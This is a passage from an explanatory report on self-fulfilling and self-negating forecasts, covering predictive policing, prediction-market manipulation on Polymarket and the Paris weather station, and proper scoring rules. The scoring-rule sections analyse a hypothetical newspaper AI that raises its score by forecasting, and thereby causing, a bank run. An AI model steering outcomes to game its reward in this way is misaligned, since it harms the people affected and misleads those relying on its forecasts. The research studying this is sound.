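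This simulation contains no patrols, so the distortion comes entirely from the residents' behaviour and does not grow from one round to the next. It is also harder to correct, because a police force knows where it sent its officers but needs a survey to learn how many victims did not report. When Akpinar and colleagues divided each forecast by the district's true reporting rate, the model flagged about the right number of squares in each district, but often the wrong ones. Correcting that would take a separate survey for each of several hundred small areas. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) offers a cheaper check that compares each area's records with those of similar areas and flags the unusual ones, but it does not estimate how much crime is missing.

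It is also unclear which neighbourhoods these models disadvantage. One American study that Akpinar and colleagues cite found that victims reported 44% of assaults by Black offenders on Black victims, a higher share than for any other combination of races. A model that relies on victims' reports might therefore send too many patrols to Black neighbourhoods where residents readily call the police.

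### Patrols that deter crime

Police forces buy these forecasts to prevent the crimes they predict. If the patrols work, a correct forecast of crime without them will look too high, as a successful dropout warning does. Suppose district A would have ten burglaries a month without patrols and district B would have nine. A patrol prevents 30% of a district's burglaries, and the force can patrol only one district. The software correctly forecasts ten for A, the patrol goes there, and A records seven.

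If the force retrains the software on that month's records, B looks worse, so the patrol moves to B. Burglaries there fall to 6.3, while A returns to ten. From then on the patrol switches districts every month, and the forecasts for both are always wrong. If the software were trained on a longer history, the patrol would instead spend about 65% of its time in A, and each district would record about eight burglaries a month. These equal counts would hide that A has more burglaries than B when neither is patrolled.

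How much patrols deter crime is still uncertain. In the Los Angeles trial, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, estimated that patrols cut crime by 7.4% when they followed the algorithm and by 3.5% when they followed analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better. Akpinar and colleagues summarise two other randomised trials. The one in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant reduction in crime. The one in Pittsburgh found that serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones, with only four arrests in 20,000 patrols.

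*Algorithmic Policing*, a working paper by Jabri (2023), compared boxes that officers patrolled with similar boxes that they did not. In November 2019, an American city of more than a million people added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used to draw its map. PredPol kept calculating the old map in the background, but officers no longer received it. Jabri compared the old map's boxes before the change, when officers saw them, with its boxes afterwards, when they did not. Serious property and violent crime was nearly 30% lower in the boxes that officers saw, and it had not moved to the neighbouring boxes. A police force could use the same design to measure the accuracy of its forecasts without the effect of deterrence, by withholding a random few of them from its officers.

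Reports of gunfire, however, increased by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, compared with an average of 0.49. Jabri suggests that residents may be more likely to report shots when the police are nearby, or that the officers heard the shots themselves. Recorded traffic incidents probably increased as well. Gunfire reports were one of the inputs to the city's forecasts, so the patrols raised that input while lowering the others. The forecast was self-negating for car theft and robbery and self-fulfilling for gunfire, at least in the records. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback loop depends on which crimes the software uses.

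The effects on arrests also differed by race. In and around the boxes, arrests for serious violent crime fell for white people but not for Black people. This does not contradict the Los Angeles result, because Brantingham and colleagues compared two ways of choosing where to patrol, while Jabri compared patrolling a place with leaving it alone.

Simulations still tend to leave out deterrence. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which uses crime data from Baltimore, omits the effect of patrols on crime and lists this among its limitations. It also applies one reporting rate to every neighbourhood, so it cannot capture the problem of uneven reporting that Akpinar and colleagues found in Bogotá.

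### A list of people in Chicago

Some police forecasts concern individuals. In 2013 the Chicago Police Department drew up a Strategic Subjects List, often called the "heat list". It named 426 people the department estimated were at the highest risk of involvement in gun violence, as offenders or victims. The department gave the names to local commanders, who were supposed to intervene. Lum and Isaac describe one case in which a commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent criminal record, to warn him against committing further crimes.

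*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. One possible explanation is that detectives with an unsolved shooting looked for suspects on the list. If so, the forecast changed the record of who commits shootings without protecting anybody. The study was not randomised, though, so people on the list may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure.

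A list like this can seem accurate because the police act on it. In *Chicago’s “Heat List” predicts arrests, doesn’t protect people or deter crime* (2016), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who blogs as mathbabe, criticised the department for citing the share of arrested people who were on its list as evidence that the list worked. If officers pay more attention to people on the list, that share will rise however accurate the forecasts are. The share of shooting victims who were on the list is a better test, because the police do not decide who gets shot.

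### Withdrawals, a European ban and new plans

Several of these systems no longer exist. Chicago stopped using its list in 2019. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, with its police chief citing the cost. The company behind PredPol, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or on an assessment of the person's personality. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on objective facts linked to a crime. The ban largely excludes forecasts about places, so it does little to interrupt the feedback loop between patrols and crime records.

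In August 2025 the British government announced plans for an AI-assisted map of England and Wales that would show where crime is likely to happen. It said it wanted the map to be running by 2030.

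## Financial markets, elections and prediction markets

A police force can act on its own forecast by moving its officers, but an option-pricing formula or an election forecast changes events only if people other than its publisher act on it. Many people in markets and elections do, and some of them have also bet on the outcome, which gives them a reason to change it deliberately.

### The formula on the trading floor

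A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, on a later date. The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in April 1973, and a few weeks later the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what a call should cost:

C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂), with d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

Here S is the share price, K the strike, T the time to expiry in years, r the interest rate, and N(d) the probability that a standard normal variable is below d. The volatility σ measures how much the share price varies over a year. Traders can look up everything except σ, which they have to estimate.

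Black and Scholes reasoned that a trader can cancel an option's risk by holding the right number of shares and continually adjusting that number. A position without risk should earn the same as a safe loan, and only one option price makes that happen. Robert C. Merton, whose father had coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy", generalized the argument.

Suppose the share price and the strike are both $100, the option has three months to run, the interest rate is zero and the volatility is 20%. The formula gives about $4. If the market price is $5, a trader who trusts the formula will sell the option and hold about half a share to cancel the risk. When enough traders do this, the price falls towards $4.

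In *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory* (2003), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo argued that the Black-Scholes formula for pricing options became more accurate partly because traders used it. In the early months of the Chicago Board Options Exchange, market prices were often 30% to 40% away from the formula's. Fischer Black sold sheets of calculated prices, which traders carried onto the floor to find overpriced or underpriced options. By 1976 to 1978, the typical gap was about 2%. Trading also became cheaper and shares became easier to borrow, which brought the market closer to the formula's assumptions.

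A stricter test is to run the formula backwards to find the volatility that would justify an option's market price. For the $5 option above, this implied volatility is 25%. Options on the same share with the same expiry date should all have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike price, because the share has only one volatility. By the mid-1980s this was nearly true of options on the main American share index. On 19 October 1987, American share prices fell by more than 20%. At a volatility of 20% a year, the standard deviation of one day's change is about 1.3%, so such a fall was practically impossible under the formula. Ever since, options that protect against a large fall have cost more than the formula predicts.

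MacKenzie later sorted such cases into three types, summarised in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026). Performativity is generic if people use the model, effective if its use changes their behaviour, and Barnesian, after the sociologist Barry Barnes, if its use makes the world resemble it more. Effective performativity therefore includes self-defeating forecasts. Traders still use the formula today, but with a different volatility for each strike, so its performativity remains effective and is no longer fully Barnesian.

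MacKenzie also described the reverse case, in which using a model makes the world less like the model. Before the crash, many funds had bought "portfolio insurance", a strategy, based on option theory, of selling as prices fall. This selling may have deepened the crash and helped end the formula's good fit to market prices, although economists disagree about how much it contributed.

We cannot observe how an options exchange would have developed without the Black–Scholes formula, and falling costs might have brought prices close to it anyway. But prices stopped fitting the formula in 1987, so the earlier fit was not a permanent feature of share options. De Unánue and Sobrino go further and claim that all machine-learning systems in use are at least effectively performative. That claim has to be tested case by case, because an institution can buy a forecast and then ignore it.

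### Election forecasts and turnout

An election forecaster can express a lead as a vote share or as a chance of winning. If the leading candidate is forecast to win 52% of the vote, with a standard error of two points, her chance of winning is about 84%. The 84% makes a close race sound settled, though both numbers come from the same polls.

Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested whether people respond differently to forecasts of vote share and forecasts of the chance of winning. In a survey experiment, they showed Americans one or the other for an invented race. People who saw chances of winning were more certain of the result, and many confused the two kinds of number. In a second experiment, participants played a game in which voting cost them money and they earned more if their side won. They voted less when the forecast gave one side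 a much higher chance of winning. Vote-share forecasts had no such effect.

The researchers also used 2016 survey data, in which Democrats and independents were unusually confident of a decisive result and people with that confidence reported voting less. The researchers suggested that forecasts discourage the leading candidate's supporters most, which would make a forecast of victory self-negating.

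Even a real effect of this kind may not change who wins. If 2% of the leader's supporters stay home in the example above, and none of her opponent's do, her expected share falls from 52% to about 51.5% and her chance of winning from 84% to 77%. Nearly 8% would have to stay home to make the race even.

The game is a poor model of a national election in one respect. Its players weighed a fee against a chance of affecting the result, whereas a voter among millions has almost no chance of doing so and may vote out of duty or habit. The 2016 figures are correlations, which could arise because people less interested in politics are both more confident and less likely to vote.

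In a field experiment, *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) showed voters different polls before elections for state governor, some suggesting a close race and some not. The polls changed what voters believed about the race but had little effect on whether they voted. However, *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2017) found higher turnout in Switzerland when polls before a referendum were closer, especially where newspapers reported on them most. Neither study tested forecasts given as chances of winning, the format that Westwood and colleagues blame. The result from Westwood and colleagues is therefore evidence about how people read probabilities, but weak evidence that forecasts have made any candidate lose an election.

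### Bets that pay people to act

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Traders read the price as a probability, so 30 cents means a 30% chance. Unlike an election forecaster, someone who holds a contract has a direct financial interest in the result.

Someone who holds N contracts that each pay $1 if an event happens gains N × Δp dollars, on average, by raising the event's probability by Δp. This is profitable if it costs less than that. Suppose a trader spends $500 on 10,000 contracts at 5 cents each. If the event's true probability is 1%, she can expect to get $100 back. If she can raise it to 34%, she can expect $3,400, so it is worth spending up to $3,300 to do so. A forecaster paid for accuracy has a similar incentive, because he earns more if events match his forecast.

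Economists have mostly been unconcerned about traders who try to manipulate the forecasts in these markets. Hanson and Oprea argued in 2009 that a trader who pushes a price away from its correct value can improve accuracy, because he gives better-informed traders a reason to bet against him. Rhode and Strumpf reported in 2008 that prices soon recovered from past attempts at manipulation. But if a trader changes the event itself to match his bet, the better-informed traders who bet against him lose, and the market has no error left to correct.

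### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) examines contracts of this kind on Polymarket, a prediction market that records its trades on a public blockchain. On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched bets on whether the price of Bitcoin would rise or fall over each five-minute window. Each result depended on two readings from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges.

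A trader who holds the "up" contract can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to lift its price above the starting level and win the bet. In the median five-minute window, people traded $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, and about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket. But the price typically changed by only 0.066% from start to finish, so a small purchase near the end could decide a close bet without the trader having to outspend everyone else for the full five minutes.

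To look for such pushes, the researchers compared Binance trading before and after the launch. After the launch, net order flow (the gap between the buying and selling that traders initiate) in the last ten seconds of a window, relative to the rest of the window, was 50% higher than before. The increase was almost four times as large in the roughly 6% of windows that were still near even, with the "up" contract between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end. Within ten seconds after the close, the Bitcoin price reversed about a quarter of its last movement in these windows and a tenth in the others. If traders had been acting on news, the movement should have lasted.

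Dai and colleagues then flagged the 10% of windows with the most unusual final burst (1,613 of 16,073). Their measure compares the burst with typical order flow earlier in the same window and does not use the result or the contract's price. When the market gave one side at least a 90% chance ten seconds before the end, that side lost 1% of the time in ordinary windows and 34% of the time in flagged windows where the burst went against it. In near-even windows, the less likely side won 65% of the time when the burst favoured it and 41% otherwise.

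The extra upsets across all levels of confidence add up to about 280 reversed results in two months, or about one in six of the flagged windows and under 2% of all windows. This figure is too high because it assumes that the bursts caused every extra upset. Genuine news can also make people buy Bitcoin heavily in the last ten seconds, and the side that benefits will then win more often without any manipulation.

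The study labelled a wallet a manipulator if it traded in at least five flagged windows and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 met this test, and together they made $8.2 million in flagged windows and roughly broke even in the rest. In the flagged windows, retail traders lost $7.6 million and professional market makers, who quote prices to both buyers and sellers, lost $0.6 million.

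These profits are the least convincing part of the study. People selected for winning a set of volatile bets will have large winnings on those bets even if they were only lucky, and they will tend to break even on others. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their test selects on profit, not observed intent. They report that other thresholds give similar results, but changing the threshold does not remove this problem. The $8.2 million is better read as an estimate of what likely manipulators won than as a total of proven fraud.

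The trading itself may also have been innocent. A market maker who has sold many "up" contracts might buy Bitcoin to hedge against a price rise. Dai and colleagues reply that he would build up that hedge gradually as he sold the contracts, but the buying came in one burst at the end. Also, when one side is already 90% likely to win, small changes in the Bitcoin price hardly affect the contract's value, so he has almost nothing to hedge.

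### The change of rule in August 2026

The strongest evidence came from a change in how the contract settles. Dai and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 30 June 2026, Bloomberg reported on it on 15 July, and Polymarket announced new settlement rules on 30 July. The five-minute contract had settled on a single price reading. It used a 30-second average for a week, then switched on 14 August to the average price over the last 60 seconds. Pushing the price in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price by only a sixth as much as it did under the single reading.

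The researchers compared the 79 days before the switch with the 79 days from 14 August. The extra order flow in the last ten seconds fell from 30% to 13% and was no longer concentrated in near-even windows. Before the switch, when a burst went against a side with at least a 90% chance, that side lost 27% of the time. Afterwards it lost 2.5% of the time, close to the 2.0% in ordinary windows. The 921 wallets that met the profit test before the switch had made $7.4 million in flagged windows. Afterwards, 323 of them kept trading, and the group made $8,000.

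The collapse in profits adds little evidence, because wallets that had won by luck would also have stopped winning. The change in order flow and reversals is harder to explain by luck, because it covers all traders. Publicity may also have scared off some manipulators, since the study had been public for more than five weeks when the rule changed. Over the 79 days before the switch, the jump in near-even windows was about 3.3 times as large as elsewhere, not far below the figure for the contract's first two months. But about half of those 79 days came before the study's release, so this does not rule out an effect of publicity. Dai and colleagues found little sign that manipulators had learned by the end of October to spread a push over the full minute.

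### Words on a call and a thermometer in Paris

Some events are much easier to influence than the price of Bitcoin. In October 2025, traders on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket bet roughly $84,000 on which words Coinbase's managers would say during the company's quarterly call with investors. Bloomberg and other outlets reported that the chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended the call by saying he had been watching the market and then reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Everyone who had bet against those words lost as a result. Armstrong treated it as a joke, and no evidence emerged that he had placed a bet himself.

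Someone may have altered the temperature readings used to settle Polymarket bets on Paris's daily high, rather than the temperature itself. The bets relied on one weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reported that the reading suddenly rose by 4°C on the evening of 6 April 2026. On the evening of 15 April it rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, and humidity dropped sharply at about the same time. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) adds that no neighbouring station recorded the same changes.

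Traders had bet about $1.4 million on the two days' temperatures, more than twice the usual volume per contract. On 15 April, one trader bet that the day's high would not be 18°C and made over $21,000. Ta Nea reported a return of 180 times the stake, so the stake was about $120 and the market price implied a chance of about half a percent that the high would not be 18°C.

France's weather service, Météo-France, filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering with a data system. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026), in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, noted speculation about a battery-powered hairdryer but wrote that the cause was unconfirmed. Tampering is still only suspected, but if bettors did it, they changed the reading that decided the bet without warming the air over Paris.

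Bettors could also try to influence a prediction market's outcome by pressuring the person who records the event. The Straits Times mentions an Israeli journalist who said Polymarket users had pressed him to change a story about missile strikes.

### What influence costs and who pays

| Route | Cost of influence | Stake | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option formula | None beyond publishing it; traders act for their own profit | Traders' own positions | Anyone who trades at a price the formula gets wrong |
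| Election forecast | None beyond publishing it | Usually no bet on the result | A candidate whose supporters stay home |
| Bitcoin push | A small trading loss, plus fees | About $5,100 gained per flagged window | Mostly retail traders |
| Words on a call | A few seconds of speech | About $84,000 bet by others | Those who bet against the words |
| Paris thermometer (suspected) | A source of heat and the risk of prosecution | Over $21,000 gained on about $120 | Other bettors and users of the readings |

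The Bitcoin push costs much less than the amount traded, because the manipulator can resell what she buys. If she buys $1 million of Bitcoin at an average of 0.02% above the starting price and sells it at the starting price, she loses $200 plus trading fees. In Paris, the penalty for the suspected offence, up to seven years in prison under French law, was probably a bigger deterrent than the price of the equipment.

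Manipulation can cause losses for people who never traded with the manipulator. In Dai and colleagues' model, a Bitcoin dealer cannot tell whether a late purchase is an attempt to push up the price or an ordinary order, so he raises his price by less than he otherwise would. An honest holder of the "up" contract who needs that rise is therefore less likely to win. In their numerical example, she pays 50 cents for a contract that pays out 47% of the time. The model also predicts that the market maker who sells her the contract will profit from her loss, but market makers lost money in the flagged windows.

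The Bitcoin price also becomes less informative at settlement, although the market looks healthier because dealers offer to trade more. The airport in Paris used the same readings for safety. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who had alerted Météo-France, was watching the station because his firm certifies insurance policies that pay out automatically when the weather meets set conditions.

### What settlement rules can fix

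A settlement rule can reduce how far a given push moves the settlement price, as Polymarket's 60-second average did. But an average does not remove the incentive to push. If traders hold six times as many contracts, a push that moves the settlement price a sixth as far may be profitable again. Exchanges can limit how many contracts each person holds, but a trader on a public blockchain can spread her holdings over several wallets.

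A longer bet also helps, because a late push matters only if the price is still close to its starting point, which is less likely after more time. On Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, Dai and colleagues found that final order flow rose only 7%, with no reversal. But if prices simply drifted at random, they would be only about 1.7 times as likely to finish close enough for a given push to matter after five minutes as after fifteen. The length of the bet may therefore not explain the whole difference between the five- and fifteen-minute contracts, especially as the two estimates come from different periods.

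Another safeguard is to settle contracts on a price set by many people's orders. The Nasdaq-100 index options that American regulators approved in April 2026 pay a fixed sum or nothing, like prediction-market contracts, but they settle at the price from the exchange's closing auction. To move that price, a trader would have to outweigh all of that day's closing orders.

The equivalent for weather contracts is to combine readings from several stations and reject those that neighbouring stations contradict. Polymarket moved its Paris contract to another airport, Le Bourget, on 19 April, but according to Ta Nea it did not reverse the payouts, and critics objected that the bet still depended on a single source. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that Kalshi agreed in August 2026 to verify some of its weather contracts with data from The Weather Company. Whether that protects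 against someone heating a thermometer depends on how many instruments contribute to each figure.

Averaging or extra data could not have protected the bets on Coinbase's call, because Armstrong did say the words and the record was accurate. American law already requires contracts to be "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and an exchange can apply that test only when it decides what to list. It can also forbid people to bet on events they control, but their friends may still bet, and Armstrong apparently said the words without having placed a bet.

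## What a scored forecaster gains by moving the outcome

A forecaster paid for accuracy can profit by changing the outcome, as a trader with a bet can. How much she can gain depends on the scoring rule, the formula that turns her forecast and the outcome into a score.

### Rules that reward honesty

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p that an event will happen. Let y be 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The quadratic rule gives her a score of 1 − (p − y)². The logarithmic rule gives her ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. Developers train language models using the negative of the logarithmic score as the loss.

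Let q be the probability she privately believes. If her forecast has no effect on the event, her expected quadratic score is

q[1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − q)[1 − p²] = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

As in the coin example, one term reflects the event's uncertainty and the other the forecast's error. She cannot change the first, and the second is zero only when p equals q, so her expected score is highest when she states what she believes. If she believes the probability is 70%, her expected score is 0.79 if she says 70% and 0.70 if she says 100%.

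Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster maximizes her expected score by stating her true belief, and strictly proper if every other answer gives a lower expected score. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper. If she believes the probability is q and states p, her expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q.

Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. If the score were 1 minus the distance between p and y, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a score of 0.58 for reporting 70% and 0.70 for reporting 100%, so she would round every forecast to 0 or 100%.

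Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecaster expects a score of 1 for an event she is certain about and 0.75 for one she puts at 50%. Under every strictly proper rule, her expected score plotted against her belief is a curve that bends upwards everywhere, because the rule must reward better information. Suppose half of all cases have a 10% risk and half have a 90% risk. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who can tell them apart expects 0.91, while one who can't says 50% each time and expects 0.75.

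This does no harm if the forecaster has no influence over the events, since she cannot choose which ones she has to forecast. The early theory assumed she had none. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that a 1956 paper by McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays her can influence the event.

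### Choosing between honest forecasts

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop that assumption. They write f(p) for the probability that the forecaster believes the event will have once she has announced p. Her expected quadratic score becomes

1 − f(p)[1 − f(p)] − [p − f(p)]².

They call a forecast honest if p = f(p), so the honest forecasts are the fixed points of f. They use this standard because nobody can draw conclusions from a forecast if p and f(p) can differ by any amount.

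At a fixed point the last term is zero, so the expected score depends only on how uncertain the event is. With a symmetric scoring rule, which treats the event and its absence alike, a forecaster choosing among several fixed points therefore does best at the one furthest from 50%. For the firm that has to renew its loans, the correct forecasts were 10%, 45% and 80%, so a forecaster with a quadratic score would prefer 10%. This suits the firm only by luck. If the correct forecasts had been 20%, 45% and 90%, the same forecaster would have preferred 90%, where failure is nearly certain. With an asymmetric rule the best fixed point may not be the one furthest from 50%, but it is always the lowest or the highest, because the expected score of an honest forecast is a convex function of the probability.

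An asymmetric rule can favour whichever outcome its designer chooses. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 1 to the quadratic score whenever the event happens. A forecaster without influence cannot affect whether she gets the bonus, so the rule remains strictly proper. Her expected score for an honest forecast of p is now 1 + p², which increases with p. A forecaster with influence will therefore prefer the highest fixed point. A bonus for the event not happening would make her prefer the lowest.

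### Forecasting a bank run

In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run after a forecast of p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so these are the three honest forecasts. Under the quadratic rule, 10% and 90% tie for the best expected score among the three. The system can score even better with some forecasts that are not honest.

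| Forecast of a run | Actual probability of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 8.2% | 0.922 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.910 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.760 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.910 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.946 |

The best-scoring forecast is that a run is certain. Readers respond by withdrawing their money, and the bank suffers a run 94.6% of the time. Among forecasts that leave the bank probably safe, the best-scoring is 3.1%, which understates the risk by about five points. Forecasting a certain run instead improves the score by only 0.024, but it raises the chance of a run from 8% to 95%.

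The forecaster scores best by causing a run because readers react slightly asymmetrically, not because the scoring rule favours runs. A forecast of 100% leaves a 5.4% chance of no run, while a forecast of 0% leaves an 8.1% chance of a run. With a slightly different response curve, the same system would have calmed everybody down. The logarithmic rule also leads to a run here, with a best forecast of about 97%, which produces a run 94% of the time.

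A designer who does not want a bank run can add a bonus to the score when no run happens. With a bonus of 1, the forecast with the highest expected score is about 2%, and the actual probability of a run is 8%. The forecast is still wrong by six percentage points, but the system no longer gains from causing a run.

### A forecast as a set of bets

An old result, restated in *Proper Calibeating* (2026), explains these incentives. A scoring rule is proper exactly when its scores equal the payoffs of somebody who makes the best choice in some decision problem. For the quadratic rule, the decision can be how many contracts to buy.

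Under the quadratic score, a forecast of 0% earns 1 if the event does not happen and 0 if it does, which is like holding one contract against the event. Raising the forecast to p is like buying 2p contracts that each pay 1 if the event happens, at prices that rise steadily from 0 to p. The average price is p/2, so the contracts cost p² in total. The forecaster ends up with 2p − p² if the event happens and 1 − p² if it does not, which are her quadratic scores. If she believes the event has a 70% chance, she buys every contract priced below 0.70 and then stops, so an honest forecast is best when she cannot influence the outcome.

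At that point she holds 1.4 contracts for the event and one against it. Her net position is 0.4, and in general it is 2p − 1. Now suppose her forecast affects the event. If she buys a little beyond 0.70, she overpays slightly for the extra contracts, but the purchase makes the event more likely and raises the value of everything she already holds. She should stop only when the loss on the last contract equals the gain on the rest:

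2[p − f(p)] = f′(p) × (2p − 1).

Here f′(p) is the strength of her influence, the number of points by which the true probability moves for each point of forecast. Dividing by 2 gives the error in her best forecast:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½).

For the self-fulfilling coin, the influence was a quarter of a point and the optimal forecast was 90%, so the formula gives an error of 0.25 × 0.4, or ten percentage points, as before.

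The error is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or her net position is zero, which under the quadratic rule happens at 50%. This explains one of the main results of Oesterheld and colleagues, that if f is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, the probability that an honest forecast strictly between 0 and 100% is also the best one is zero. They also show that for any strictly proper rule and any such honest forecast, there is an f that damps the forecaster's influence and has no other fixed point, but under which she still scores better by announcing something else.

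No strictly proper scoring rule can remove a forecaster's stake in the outcome at every forecast. The difference between what she earns if the event happens and what she earns if it does not must grow with her forecast, or she would have no reason to raise the forecast when her belief rises. That difference can therefore be zero at one forecast at most, and at every other forecast she earns more from one outcome than from the other.

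### How large the error can be

The error is at most the forecaster's influence times a ratio that depends on the scoring rule, which is her net position divided by how fast that position grows with the forecast. This ratio is never more than 0.5 for the quadratic rule and about 0.22 for the logarithmic rule. If raising the forecast by one point raises the probability of the outcome by a quarter of a point, the error is at most 12.5 points under the quadratic rule and 5.6 under the logarithmic one. With the self-fulfilling coin, the logarithmic rule would lead to a forecast of 84% when the true probability is 78.5%, while the quadratic rule would lead to a forecast of 90% when it is 80%.

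The difference arises because the logarithmic rule penalises false certainty without limit. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong scores minus infinity. Under the quadratic rule, the best forecast is often exactly 0% or 100%, as it was for the bank.

Based on the Mexican credit card trial, a one-point change in the forecast is estimated to move the probability of the outcome by about a twelfth of a point. With that much influence, the forecast with the best expected score would be off by at most about four points under the quadratic rule and two under the logarithmic rule.

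A forecaster with a small error can still have changed a lot, because the best forecast can be much further from the honest one than from the outcome it brings about. Oesterheld and colleagues bound its distance from the honest forecast by the bound on the error divided by one minus the influence. This bound becomes useless as the influence approaches one, and they prove that no better bound is possible.

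In one example, 80% is the only forecast that matches the probability it produces. For each point the forecast drops below 80%, the true probability falls by 0.97 points. A forecaster who honestly says 80% expects a quadratic score of 0.84. One who says 0% brings the probability down to 2.4% and expects 0.976. Her error is only 2.4 points, so an accuracy check would find almost nothing wrong, even though her forecast made a likely event rare.

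In simulations of forecasters under the quadratic rule, covering yes-or-no events with influence between zero and one, the worst errors matched the bound exactly up to an influence of 0.5, where the error can reach 25 percentage points. Beyond that, the worst error shrinks because the forecast nearly makes itself true and cannot go above 100%.

A test on events with five possible outcomes used 1,000 random response functions. A forecast that gave one outcome a probability of 100% led to a randomly chosen distribution over the five outcomes, and a mixed forecast led to the corresponding mixture of those distributions. The search for the best-scoring forecast finished in time for 948 of the functions. The average error was 0.100, measured as the straight-line distance between the forecast and the true probabilities. An error of that size is about the same as putting seven percentage points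 too many on one outcome and seven too few on another. A quarter of the errors were above 0.138. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.152 away from the honest forecast.

These numbers depend on the random functions, which gave the forecaster a lot of influence. The researchers' fitted line implies an average of about 0.56, nearly seven times the Mexican figure. The simulations show that errors of this size are common when forecasts have strong effects, but they don't show that such errors are common among real forecasters.

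### Dividing the influence among traders

Prediction markets can divide influence among traders, as competition divides it among firms. *Evidence Markets* (2026) describes the standard academic design, the logarithmic market scoring rule. Traders arrive one after another and announce a complete forecast, and each earns a fixed multiple of the difference between her logarithmic score and the previous trader's. The sponsor can lose at most that multiple times the natural logarithm of the number of outcomes, or about $69 with a multiple of $100 and two outcomes.

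A trader who leaves the forecast unchanged earns nothing whether or not the event happens. One who moves it from 50% to 70% loses $51 if the event does not happen and gains $34 if it does, so she is $85 better off if it does.

Oesterheld and colleagues study a simpler market, whose published forecast is a capital-weighted average of the traders' forecasts. The maximum error of each trader is proportional to her share of the capital. If each one-point change in the published forecast moves the probability by a quarter of a point, a trader with 1% of the capital misstates the probability by at most about an eighth of a point under the quadratic rule. A trader with half the capital still has a strong incentive to exaggerate, so the published forecast can be wrong even when the small traders are all nearly right.

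The result covers only influence that works through the forecast. The suspected manipulators on Polymarket bought Bitcoin itself, so a small share of the betting did not limit their influence.

### Designing a better rule

The error depends on the shape of the scoring rule, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes-or-no events, a rule whose stakes grow exponentially can keep it small. The expected score for an honest forecast p is e^(Kp)/K, where K is a number the designer chooses. The net position, e^(Kp), grows at a rate of K times its own size, so the error is at most the influence divided by K. When the influence is 0.25, setting K to 25 keeps the error within one percentage point.

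This guarantee requires stakes that vary enormously with the true probability. With K at 25, the penalty for the same misstatement is about 270,000 times as large when the true probability is 75% as when it is 25%. A sponsor would have to pay very large sums for accuracy at one probability and fractions of a cent at another, and an AI system trained on such a rule might learn to forecast well only where the stakes are high. Every rule with this kind of guarantee provably has the same defect, and the required variation grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

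Even then, the rule makes forecasts accurate but leaves the forecaster with a stake in the outcome. The exponential rule rewards high probabilities, so it favours the highest fixed point. For the newspaper's system, a K of 125 keeps the error below one percentage point. The highest-scoring forecast is then 91%, and a run does happen 91% of the time. A mirrored rule that rewards low probabilities would favour calm, but the designer would have to know in advance which outcome is good.

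For three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. With two outcomes, a forecaster can only shift probability one way or the other, and a steep enough rule penalizes both shifts heavily. With three, the possible forecasts form a triangle, and the honest score forms a bowl above it, with level lines along which the score is constant. Two nearby forecasts on one line score almost the same whatever happens, so announcing one when the other is true lowers the score very little. The forecaster gains if that misstatement moves the true probabilities to a higher point on the bowl.

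The proof constructs such a case for every rule, but the error it establishes is only about 1.3% of the influence when the influence is weak. It therefore shows that no rule is perfect, but not how good the best one could be.

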